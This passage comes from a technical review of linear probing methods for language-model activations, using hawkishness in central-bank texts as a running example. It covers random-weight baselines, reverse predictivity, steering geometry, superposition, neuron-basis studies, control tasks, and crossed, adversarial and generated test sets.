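where $K$ is an upper limit on the size of a feature and $R$ measures how complicated the quantities are relative to the features. For two quantities, with $K = R = 1$, an error of 0.05 and a probability of 90%, this gives 2/(0.05 × 0.1) = 400 features. If $R$ is 10, it gives 40,000, far more than the 4,096 numbers in an activation. The theorem also guarantees only that a good readout exists. Finding it may take more labelled texts than a researcher has.

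The argument shows only what could happen, so experiments have to measure how much of it occurs in practice. In language models, that seems to depend on the property being probed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging demonstration in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Its language example uses BERT, an older model, with random weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on each sentence's averaged activations predicted sentiment with what the paper calls nontrivial accuracy. A likely reason is that each word still has its own vector in a random network, so the average preserves some information about which words appeared.

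Probes on randomly initialised models do much worse when the property depends on how words combine. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B descriptions of family trees, metro maps and other structures, with the relations in random order. They then listed the people or places again and read the activations at that second list. They fitted a linear map to put closely related items close together. The rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones peaked at about 0.80 in the trained model and was near zero in a randomly initialised copy. Bao and colleagues' random-weight check on true and false statements supports the same conclusion.

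Hawkishness probably depends partly on which words a sentence contains and partly on how the sentence uses them. A network with the same architecture but random weights is therefore a useful baseline alongside a word count.

### Predicting activations from concepts

Kutluozen and colleagues also ask how much of the representation the probed concepts account for. To find out, they predict the activations from factors such as hawkishness, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations.

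They define a *linear world model* as a representation that is almost entirely a linear function of a chosen set of factors. For an input $x$, they write the activation as

$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $\tilde z$ contains the factors, transformed to have unit variance and no correlation with each other, and $\mu$ is a constant vector. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, must be uncorrelated with the factors. The representation is a linear world model if the variance of $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the variance that the factors contribute. This condition is much stronger than being able to read the factors with a probe.

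Their main diagnostic, reverse predictivity, uses $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction explains. Forward $R^2$ measures how well activations predict the factors, and reverse $R^2$ how well the factors $z$ predict the activations:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}\,z(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

$W_{\text{rev}}$ contains the weights of the best linear prediction of the activations from the factors. Reverse $R^2$ is the fraction of the activations' total variance that this prediction explains.

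Suppose an activation has eight numbers. The first two are the two factors, each with a variance of 1. The other six are unrelated to the factors and to each other, and each has a variance of 3. A probe can recover both factors perfectly, so forward $R^2$ is 1. But the total variance is 2 + 18 = 20, and the factors explain only 2 of it, so reverse $R^2$ is 0.1.

Two factors can explain at most as much variance as the two directions with the most variance, which here account for 6 of the total 20. The maximum reverse $R^2$ is therefore 0.3, and the factors reach a third of it. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting reverse $R^2$ relative to this maximum, because the maximum is low for any small set of factors when a representation is spread over many directions.

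Spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along the directions with the most variance. To compute it for $r$ independent factors, one takes the top $r$ principal components of the activations, scales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each component that is a linear function of the factors. In the example it is zero, because the top components all come from the six unrelated numbers.

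The remaining diagnostic is whether the probe transfers to new conditions. It should if the language model has a linear world model, but a probe that relies on a complicated feature map may work only within the range of its training data.

### What the simulation found

To test the diagnostics, Kutluozen and colleagues used a case with a known answer. They drew pairs of random numbers between −1 and 1, turned each pair into 256 random cosines, and fed these into small nonlinear networks. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the original two numbers through a linear readout. Some of the trained networks also had weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the transfer test, they fitted a probe to pairs near (0, 0) and tested it on pairs further out.

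| Network, width 1,024 | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Transfer $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Forward $R^2$ cannot distinguish the three networks, since it was already close to 1 for the random network at a width of about 100. Reverse $R^2$ separates them clearly, while the other two diagnostics work better in narrower networks. The transfer result is a reason for caution when using probes, because a probe on a wide random network still explained 89% of the variance outside its training range.

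The two trained networks also differ, although both output the numbers perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay causes the difference. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so penalising large weights leads the network to give the number more variance. Reverse $R^2$ therefore depends partly on the training method, and a low value doesn't mean that the network failed to learn the factor.

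### From images to text

Kutluozen and colleagues tested pretrained models only on images. Their main test used generated cartoon scenes, drawn in two styles, with people and animals at known positions. A probe on DINOv3, a widely used vision model, recovered 12 position coordinates with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. A probe on the same architecture with random weights reached 0.66 when the ridge penalty was well chosen. The trained and random models differed much more in reverse predictivity. In one of the styles, the trained model reached 35% of the ceiling and the random one reached 5%.

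Training the probe on one style and testing it on the other lowered the average correlation with the true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training the network had therefore produced directions that partly survived a change of style. On photographs of faces, two pretrained models reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, against 7 to 11% for random weights. On two other image collections, however, the pretrained model had a higher forward $R^2$ but a lower reverse $R^2$ than its random counterpart, so the diagnostics sometimes give conflicting evidence about what training adds.

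The random-features theorem applies to text as well as images. Kutluozen and colleagues say the diagnostics should also work on language models once researchers specify the factors. That is difficult for a central bank speech, because it was not generated from a list of 12 numbers. A low reverse $R^2$ for hawkishness alone would be unsurprising, because a general-purpose model has to represent grammar, names, dates and much else. In larger DINOv3 models, the positions could be decoded better even though they accounted for less of the variance. For someone who wants a hawkishness score, transfer to other speakers and document types is probably the most informative of the three tests.

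### Why concepts might be linear

The random-features argument explains how a probe could succeed without a meaningful direction, but there are also reasons to expect one. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that attention copies information between tokens through a linear map, and that the model's output layer is also linear. They prove that any feature the model reads through such a map must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. However, the proof assumes that a linear map can decode the feature in every context, which is most of the conclusion. It doesn't establish that the model reads hawkishness this way.

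Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, but replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those the probe also succeeded. A linear output layer seems to encourage representations that a linear probe can decode.

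Saurez and colleagues also compared words with descriptions. In 91.5% of the attention heads of a Llama 3 model, the activations for a country's name were on average more similar to those for descriptions of that country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than to those for descriptions of other countries. A direction for France may therefore reflect more than the word "France".

Linear probes can also work when the order of words matters. Zhang and McCoy propose that a model combines each item with its role, so that "chef" as subject and "chef" as object contribute different vectors. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the item in any one role. Their approximation explained over 60% of the variance in language models' activations for simple sentences. If their account is right, a probe trained on sentences in which the central bank is hawkish might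 miss sentences in which the central bank criticises a hawkish politician, or fail to distinguish the two kinds, depending on the roles in its training texts.

### Reading and steering with one geometry

Park, Choe and Veitch give a more precise account of how reading a concept relates to changing it, which Nguyen and Leng restate. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token $y$ after a text $x$ as

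$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the last token's activation after the final layer and $\gamma(y)$ is a fixed output vector for token $y$. The log-odds of "raise" over "cut" are therefore $\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{raise})-\gamma(\text{cut})\big)$. The difference between the two output vectors acts as a linear probe built into the model. If other pairs of words that express the same concept differ in the same direction, that direction, $\bar\gamma_W$, represents the concept $W$.

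To steer the model, a researcher needs a vector to add to $\lambda$. It should raise the log-odds of "raise" without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the next word is English or French. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if they can vary freely of each other. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that puts such concepts at right angles. Their main example is

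$$\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The steering vector is then $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. Adding it changes the log-odds for concept $Z$ by $\bar\gamma_Z\cdot\bar\lambda_W$, which equals the causal inner product of the two concepts and is therefore zero.

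Suppose the output vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1. The direction from "cut" to "raise" is (2, 1), and the direction from English to French is (2, −1). Adding (2, 1) to the activation increases the log-odds of "raise" over "cut" by 5, but it also increases the log-odds of French over English by 3. Dividing each coordinate of (2, 1) by its variance gives the steering vector (0.5, 1), which increases the log-odds of "raise" by 2 and leaves those of French unchanged. As with probe weights and patterns, the best vector for reading a concept differs from the best vector for changing it, and a covariance matrix converts one into the other.

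The framework shows that reading and steering can be two uses of one representation, but only under its assumptions. One assumption is that the covariance formula puts separable concepts at right angles, and this geometry cannot be confirmed from the model's outputs. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can transform all the output vectors and compensate in the activations without changing any probability, but the ordinary angles between vectors do change. This is one reason *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same.

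The framework also applies only to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. Nguyen and Leng object that even "king" and "queen" are an ambiguous pair, since they differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. No single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue, and a single token rarely makes a policy statement hawkish. Nguyen and Leng propose using activation differences between contrasting prompts instead, dividing each difference by its length so that no one pair dominates. This extends the method to broader concepts, but it assumes that the differences scatter around one true direction. Most probes also use activations from middle layers, where the link to output probabilities is less direct.

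### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably represents more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra concepts with directions that overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a small model, built by Anthropic, that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons.

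A probe can fail even when every concept is a direction, because the directions can overlap. Suppose an activation has only two numbers to represent whether a text is hawkish, whether it mentions housing and whether it is in the past tense. The three directions could be unit vectors 120 degrees apart. A text that is only hawkish scores 1 along the hawkish direction, and a text that only mentions housing scores −0.5, so a probe can tell them apart. But the three vectors add up to zero, so a text with all three properties has the same activation as a text with none, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could distinguish them.

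With thousands of dimensions, any two directions can overlap much less. The overlap causes little error when only a few concepts are present at once, but the errors can add up in texts that combine many. A probe trained on short, simple sentences might therefore do worse on dense paragraphs from a policy report, even if the hawkish direction hasn't changed. This is also why Kutluozen and colleagues say that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

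### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may not fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models used these circles to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, Monday scores 1 along Monday's direction, while Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. A second score, along a direction at right angles to the first, separates them because Tuesday gets 0.78 and Sunday gets −0.78. Recovering a day's position on the circle therefore takes two linear probes.

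Even this well-known case is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that vary how likely each day is, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the title suggests, the alternative is a separate spoke for each day, which would be closer to the usual view of one direction per concept.

In a July 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers argue that whether features behave linearly in the mathematical sense matters more than whether they are one-dimensional. Multidimensional features would require few changes to most interpretability methods, but a failure of linearity would require new methods. For measurement, though, dimensionality matters more, because an index is a single number. If a model represented the phases of the business cycle as a circle, a score along one direction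 could give the same value to an economy entering a recession and one leaving it.

### Could single neurons replace probes?

A transformer layer also contains neurons, the hidden units in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has its own direction, which a researcher can obtain without labels or training.

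For several years, most interpretability researchers considered neurons a poor place to look for concepts, because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Superposition was the leading explanation for this. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

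In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and about 7% have two related functions. These are estimates from preliminary audits, and they depend on what counts as one function.

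In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, responds to inputs that look unrelated but adds "John" to the output both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels.

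Critics have questioned how simple this makes the whole model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Within model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

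Even if every neuron had only one job, overlapping directions would still be a problem for probes. Most probes read from the residual stream, which in Llama 3 8B is 4,096 numbers wide. The model's 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) all write to it, so their vectors have to overlap.

Neurons also seem to be worse detectors than probes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These usually did better than keyword or similarity search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. A probe is therefore still the better choice of detector for an economist with labelled sentences. Neurons may be more useful for checking what the probe measures. If its direction mostly matches neurons that respond to the words "inflation" and "tightening",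 the probe is probably detecting vocabulary, even if it scores well on held-out sentences.

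## Tests on text built for the purpose

In central bankers' writing, hawkishness and hawkish vocabulary usually go together, so most real sentences can't show which of the two a probe detects. Testing this requires sentences in which the two conflict, which researchers usually write themselves or generate with a language model.

### When one word predicts the label

Suppose a training set has 100 hawkish and 100 dovish sentences, and "inflation" appears in 90 of the hawkish ones and 10 of the dovish ones. A detector that labels a sentence hawkish if it contains "inflation" and dovish otherwise gets 90% of them right. It will also get about 90% right on held-out sentences from the same source, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal that it only checks for one word.

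A crossed test set breaks the link between a word, such as "inflation", and the label. "Inflation is too high, so rates must rise" is hawkish, and "Inflation is back on target, so rates can fall" is dovish. If "inflation" appears in half the sentences of each class, a detector that labels every sentence containing the word hawkish has an accuracy of 50%. If the researcher reverses the link by putting the word in 10% of hawkish and 90% of dovish sentences, the detector's accuracy falls to 10%.

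| Test set | Detector of "inflation" | Detector of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 90% | 80% |
| Crossed evenly | 50% | 80% |
| Link reversed | 10% | 80% |

The detector in the last column makes errors, but they are unrelated to the word "inflation". It scores worse than the word detector on the ordinary test. Most real probes fall between the two, because fitting gives weight to anything that predicts the label.

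A probe that scores far below 50% has found something consistent in the texts other than the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a case where the correct label depended on which of two slots was larger and on a rule that could be flipped. Probes fitted under one version of the rule could succeed by learning which slot was larger. When the researchers flipped the rule, the probes scored 0.000 at two layers, getting every label wrong.

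A crossed test rules out only the cues that the researcher thought to cross. The two example sentences still differ in "rise" and "fall", so a probe could rely on those words.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and refit the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models, using probes that sorted the evidence given to a model into three classes. Accuracy was 69 to 91% with the real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones, which is what guessing would give. A much higher score with shuffled labels would have suggested a fault in the procedure, such as picking the best of many probes on the test texts.

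However, shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including vocabulary, so the "inflation" detector would also fall to 50%. Passing this control therefore doesn't show that a probe detects more than words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Rate" might always be an adverb, for instance. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

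$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the large neural network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. This is a good argument for simple probes, though even the ordinary linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier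 to read from the first layer.

A control task needs items that recur in the test set with the same random label. Words recur this way, but whole sentences rarely do, so giving each central bank sentence a random label amounts to the shuffled-label control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) included tasks on short word sequences in which no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probes did worse than always predicting the average, so selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. A better control for hawkishness might give each speaker a random label, which would measure how easily the probe can learn to recognise speakers.

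Control tasks can also reveal a badly chosen measure of success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes to predict an object's colour and counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the probe's top ten guesses. The probes succeeded at least 82% of the time in all six models, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and control probes did as well or better. One model's probe for capital cities scored only 40%, but this was better evidence than the colour results because its control scored 13%.

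*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity, it was the worst of the methods compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The control task requires only the identity of each word, which the activations contain, so a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe.

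Control tasks remain a standard recommendation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong, and the "inflation" detector is a counterexample, with a selectivity of 90 − 50 = 40 points against randomly shuffled labels.

To test whether a probe has learned only a suspected shortcut, researchers can compare it with a control probe that can use the same shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might only have learned their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled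 only among activations at the same position, which left position as predictive as before. The real probes scored higher than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

The same method works for the word "inflation". If the researcher shuffles labels separately among sentences with the word and sentences without it, 90% of the sentences with the word are still labeled hawkish. The word detector also scores 90% on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero.

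### Lexical and embedding baselines

A lexical baseline is a fair comparison only if it learns from the same labelled texts as the probe. It usually gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, and sometimes also counts short sequences of words or characters. An embedding baseline uses a separate model to turn each text into one vector summarising its content. If the probe only matches the embedding baseline, there is little reason to think there is anything special about the language model being studied.

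When a lexical baseline scores high, the test can't show whether the probe relies on words. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word counts did well on some standard safety datasets, especially when the same distinctive keywords appeared in training and test texts. Word counts did much worse when the researchers held out keywords or matched the vocabulary of the two classes.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) paired moral scenarios with questions about either a rule ("Given the social rule that...") or consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved..."). Half the actions in each group were acceptable. As intended, the direction for rules versus consequences was almost uncorrelated with acceptability. But each question type had its own fixed phrases, and both the probe and a word-count baseline scored 100%.

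Shi then wrote 32 new questions with fresh phrasing. The probe classified 19 correctly, while two word-count baselines got 16 and 14, and a simple search for hand-picked keywords got 24. A three-question lead over the better baseline is small on a test of this size. In another test, the probe scored at least 90% on three sources but only 52% on a fourth, where both kinds of question opened with nearly the same words. These results are weak evidence for Shi's conclusion that the probe generalises beyond the word statistics of its training templates. The low score on matching openings suggests that it relied heavily on those templates.

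### Building the pairs

It is best to remove shortcuts before training. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) generates contrasting word lists automatically and has to filter out several kinds of bad contrast. A list of clues for "bank" might include the word "bank" itself. The two sides might be near-synonyms, which leaves almost no contrast to learn. Or they might differ in style, and then the direction captures the format instead of the concept.

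Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, designed a procedure to keep such clues out. They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each passage, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write two new texts with the same sentence structure, one with a given concept and one without it. In one pair for ambition, the text with the concept was "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently", and the text without it was "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty". The researchers refined a second prompt until it agreed with at least 90% of their own labels on 360 or more examples, then used it to relabel every text. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

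On Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition that read the last token at layer 15 reached 91% accuracy. But a probe on the average of the model's starting word vectors, before any layer had added context, reached 87%. The pairs had the same sentence structure but different vocabulary, and the texts about ambitious people probably use words like "aim" and "reach" more often. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy to about 50%. Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence against a superficial link between activations and labels, but shuffling would also have removed a link through vocabulary.

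They also ran the probes on 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which only two sentences expressed the concept. The ambition probe, read at the latest token, rose above its threshold in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. The pattern disappeared when they averaged the activations of all tokens so far. They see this as evidence that the model does more than collect words. However, the average fails because 30 unrelated sentences dilute it, which would happen whatever the probe detected. A word count applied to one sentence at a time would have been a more useful comparison, because it might track the concept just as well as the probe.

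### Changing the test texts

Researchers can also leave the training texts as they are and change the test texts, so that a particular shortcut no longer works.

| Test texts | Shortcut they can expose |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases with the same meaning | Phrases or sentence patterns from training |
| Key words that never occurred in training | A memorised list of words |
| A construction that never occurred in training | A pattern specific to one kind of sentence |
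| Adversarial swaps, where a cue suggests the wrong label | Reliance on that cue, such as a word or the text's length |
| Texts from a different generator | Habits of the model that wrote the training texts |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an example of a good result on paraphrases. It trained a probe on four wordings of a prompt and tested it on a fifth, holding out each wording in turn. At two later layers, AUROC was at least 0.974 for every held-out wording.

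Tests on held-out words can give less clear results. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to tell roles apart using pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, then tested them on a new pair, such as driver and passenger. The probes scored 0.28, well below chance, at the last token of the sentence, but 0.59 to 0.64 at the word for the person. The researchers attribute the low score to the probing setup. Someone who probed only the last token could have concluded that the model has no general representation of roles.

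Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, held out whole constructions. Most moral datasets contrast a loaded word with a neutral one, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Word counts alone can separate such pairs 86% of the time. Reblitz-Richardson instead wrote 200 pairs that keep the verb fixed and change one or two milder words. There were 50 pairs for each of four constructions:

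- **Motive:** "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today", or "to humiliate" him.
- **Target:** "He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry stranger at the door", or to "the wealthy stranger".
- **Consequence:** a man keeps a secret to keep his sister "safe" or "hurt".
- **Role:** a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner.

The two sentences in a pair could differ in length by at most two words and had to share at least 60% of their content words. Neither could contain any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder". Meeting these conditions took about five rounds of rewriting, because changing a sentence's meaning usually requires changing more words than the overlap rule allows.

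Word counts still separated the pairs 63% of the time. Reblitz-Richardson points out that some success is unavoidable, since changing one word to flip the label makes that word a cue. The important test was to train on three constructions and test on the fourth, which shared almost none of its changed words with the others. In OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the probe averaged 84.8% on this test, almost the same as its 85.8% on familiar constructions, while accuracy from word counts fell to 59.8%. With the model's initial, random weights, the probe scored about 55%.

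This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on particular words, but weaker evidence that the model combines the words into a moral judgement, which is Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are different words, but all are unpleasant, and a trained model's word vectors probably reflect that. A probe for unpleasant words could therefore transfer between several of the constructions, though a word count could not. The target pairs count against this explanation, since "hungry" is hardly more pleasant than "wealthy". A baseline using averaged word vectors would have tested it directly. Reblitz-Richardson also describes tests with held-out words, paraphrases and adversarial swaps but doesn't run them, on the grounds that the held-out constructions make all but the paraphrases unnecessary.

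### Misleading cues

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report the clearest adversarial test in *Structured but Silent*. They trained probes to predict three things about a request to an AI assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks the assistant to change something, such as a booking. Joint accuracy counts a request as correct only if all three predictions are right, so guessing gives 12.5%. They trained the probes and the baselines on the same 1,600 requests.

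They then collected 220 requests with misleading wording. One described a report called "Current Stock" that listed 44 USB-C cables, then asked how many cables the report listed. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them by labeling each one without seeing the proposed label.

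| Method | Ordinary test | Misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points on the ordinary test to 22 on the misleading one, which supports the claim that the probes detect more than the baselines do. Probes on three other models scored 58 to 62% on the misleading requests, so the result isn't peculiar to Llama. But the Llama probe's accuracy also fell by a third from its 94% on the ordinary test, which suggests that misleading wording often causes it to make errors too. The ordinary test alone would have greatly overstated the probe's reliability.

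On requests with a misleading cue, the probe was right 97% of the time when the cue was about changes, but only 73% when it was about outside information and 67% when it was about processing, where guessing gives 50%. Choo and colleagues define the label for changes by the literal verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" never counts as a booking, whatever the user intends. The probe was therefore most robust on the label that depends most directly on wording.

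### A different generator

If one language model writes both the training and test texts, a probe can learn how that model tends to express the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since GPT-4o wrote all their examples from the same prompts. Using a different model to write the test texts checks whether the probe still works when the concept is expressed in another model's style.

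*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, took this approach with 903 generated requests for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Every request mentioned demographic information, either as administrative background or with wording that subtly implied it should affect the decision. On text from a different generator, the probes had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts and 0.71 to 0.72 for embeddings.

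The probes clearly detected something the baselines missed. Even so, the 0.82 for word counts is high for a distinction meant to be subtle. Different generators seem to produce similar words when prompted to make the same distinction, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. Changing the generator therefore removes only some of the shortcuts. The embeddings' poor score also shows that a more sophisticated baseline isn't necessarily stronger.

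### How much generated text a probe needs

Training a probe on more generated text doesn't always help. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The 14 test sets covered different kinds of conversation, from medical notes to health questions with a supporting document. In most of the harm tests and all of the instruction tests, the same user message appeared with both a good and a bad reply, so recognising the topic didn't help.

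Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the training set grew and calculated the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. With detailed generation prompts, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes situations, 0.06 for harmful replies and 0.21 for following instructions.

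When a probe was trained and tested on the same kind of conversation, instructions were no harder to learn than the other two concepts, and the half-gain size was about 7 to 11 examples for all three. But a probe trained on one kind of conversation did less well on the others for instructions, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.98 for high-stakes situations. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a document or repeating an earlier answer, and training on one kind of failure doesn't help the probe much in detecting the others.

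Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. If a concept covers $K$ kinds of text and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of $T$ on the others, then a mixed training set needs roughly

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind would. When transfer is perfect, $R$ is 1. When transfer is no better than guessing, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$, so every kind needs its own full share.

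Suppose hawkishness covers five kinds of text (minutes, speeches, press conferences, interviews and forecasts) and the half-gain size for one kind is 10 sentences. If $T$ is 0.95, $R$ is 1.4 and the mixed set needs about 14 sentences to reach half the gain. If $T$ is 0.6, $R$ is 4.2 and it needs about 42. The full gain takes several times more. The rule is approximate and is based on only three concepts. It came within a factor of two of the measured value for 8 of 13 test sets with generated examples and 12 of 14 with real ones. The rule is practical because a researcher can estimate $T$ from generated text alone, before labelling any real documents.

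### Generated text and real documents

Adding more generated text can't make up for flaws in how it was generated. In Checkervarty's study, probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on every test set. Probes trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more examples were added. The generated conversations seem to have conveyed the concept but to have differed enough from real ones to limit the probe.

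Generated text has recognisable patterns. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found that linear probes can distinguish it from human writing, and that the directions they learn are similar across 16 datasets. If a researcher takes hawkish sentences from real speeches and dovish ones from a language model, the probe may learn to tell human writing from generated text instead of hawkish from dovish. Generating both classes avoids this problem. But the model still receives a different instruction for each class, and it may introduce differences the researcher didn't ask for, such as more confident speakers or shorter sentences.

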